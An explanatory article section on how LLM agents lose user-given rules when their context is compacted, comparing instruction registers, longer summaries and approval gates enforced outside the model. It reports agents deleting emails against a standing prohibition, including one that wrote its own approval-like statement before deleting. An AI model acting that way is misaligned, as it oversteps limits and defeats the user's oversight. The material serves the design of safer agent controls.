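Pinning requires someone to have identified the rule, but Yue typed hers in the middle of a chat, so no developer could have pinned it in advance. The simplest response is to ask the summariser to preserve every lasting constraint. Wang and colleagues found that this raised retention in chat sessions from 1% to 25% with one model and from 3% to 38% with another.

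Keeping instructions in a separate register worked much better. After each user message, a small language model checks for instructions that should persist and adds new ones to a list outside the conversation. The harness attaches this list to the end of every summary. The register kept 90% to 95% of the rules, and the share of responses that followed them rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Processing a 100,000-token history took at most 13 seconds.

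Three limits matter for safety:

- Retention was lowest for rules about actions, such as not sending emails, at 88% on average and 83% in chats.
- The extractor discards instructions that concern only the current task. The test rules began with "For the rest of this session", which makes them easy to recognise. Yue's rule had no such phrase and was attached to one job, so the extractor might have skipped it. The published inbox results don't include a test of this.
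- The register, as Wang and colleagues describe it, only adds entries. If a user writes "go ahead" and the next summary omits it, the agent is left with the old prohibition and without the approval. A useful register would store the stage each rule has reached, like the automaton for the hospital robot, and let the user cancel entries.

### Compacting less aggressively

Longer summaries keep more rules. When Chen raised the summary limit from 15 words to 300, the share of rules that survived rose from 23% to 88%, and violations fell from 28% to 7%. Keeping the oldest turn of the conversation along with the newest ones eliminated violations because the rule was in the oldest turn, so this method would not help with a rule given halfway through.

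Compacting earlier, while the history is short, may not preserve a rule any better over a whole session. At 10,000 tokens, the best retention was about 90%, compared with 36% for the same kind of session at 100,000. But an agent that compacts every 10,000 tokens does so about ten times in a 100,000-token session. If each compaction kept the rule with probability 90%, independently of the others, the rule would survive all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Wang and colleagues measured only single compactions and note that this trade-off is untested.

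Compacting the context later gives the agent fewer chances to lose the rule, but the context grows longer and the model may give the rule less weight. Restating the rule near the end of the context helps with both problems.

### Enforcing the rule outside the model

In the inbox experiment, the delete tool worked whenever the agent called it, so following the rule was left to the model. A harness could instead hold every deletion until the user approves it. This is a simple shield, and its memory is the automaton's single bit, which compaction doesn't affect. All 30 sessions with deletions after compaction would then have ended with a request for approval. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) recommends keeping active approvals in a store that the agent can't modify. It cites a study in which 84% to 96% of the security rules in agents' instruction files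 were not backed by an enforced control.

Such a gate suits rules about identifiable actions, such as deleting, sending, paying or opening a folder. It is harder to build for a rule like "write an original implementation", because no single tool call shows whether the agent is complying. For such rules, the agent still needs the rule's text in its context, and someone has to check the result.

The approval must also come from the user through a channel that the model can't write to. In one of the 13 sessions that went wrong after the user restated the rule, the agent wrote a statement resembling an approval and then deleted an email. A gate that checked the agent's own context for approval could have accepted that statement.
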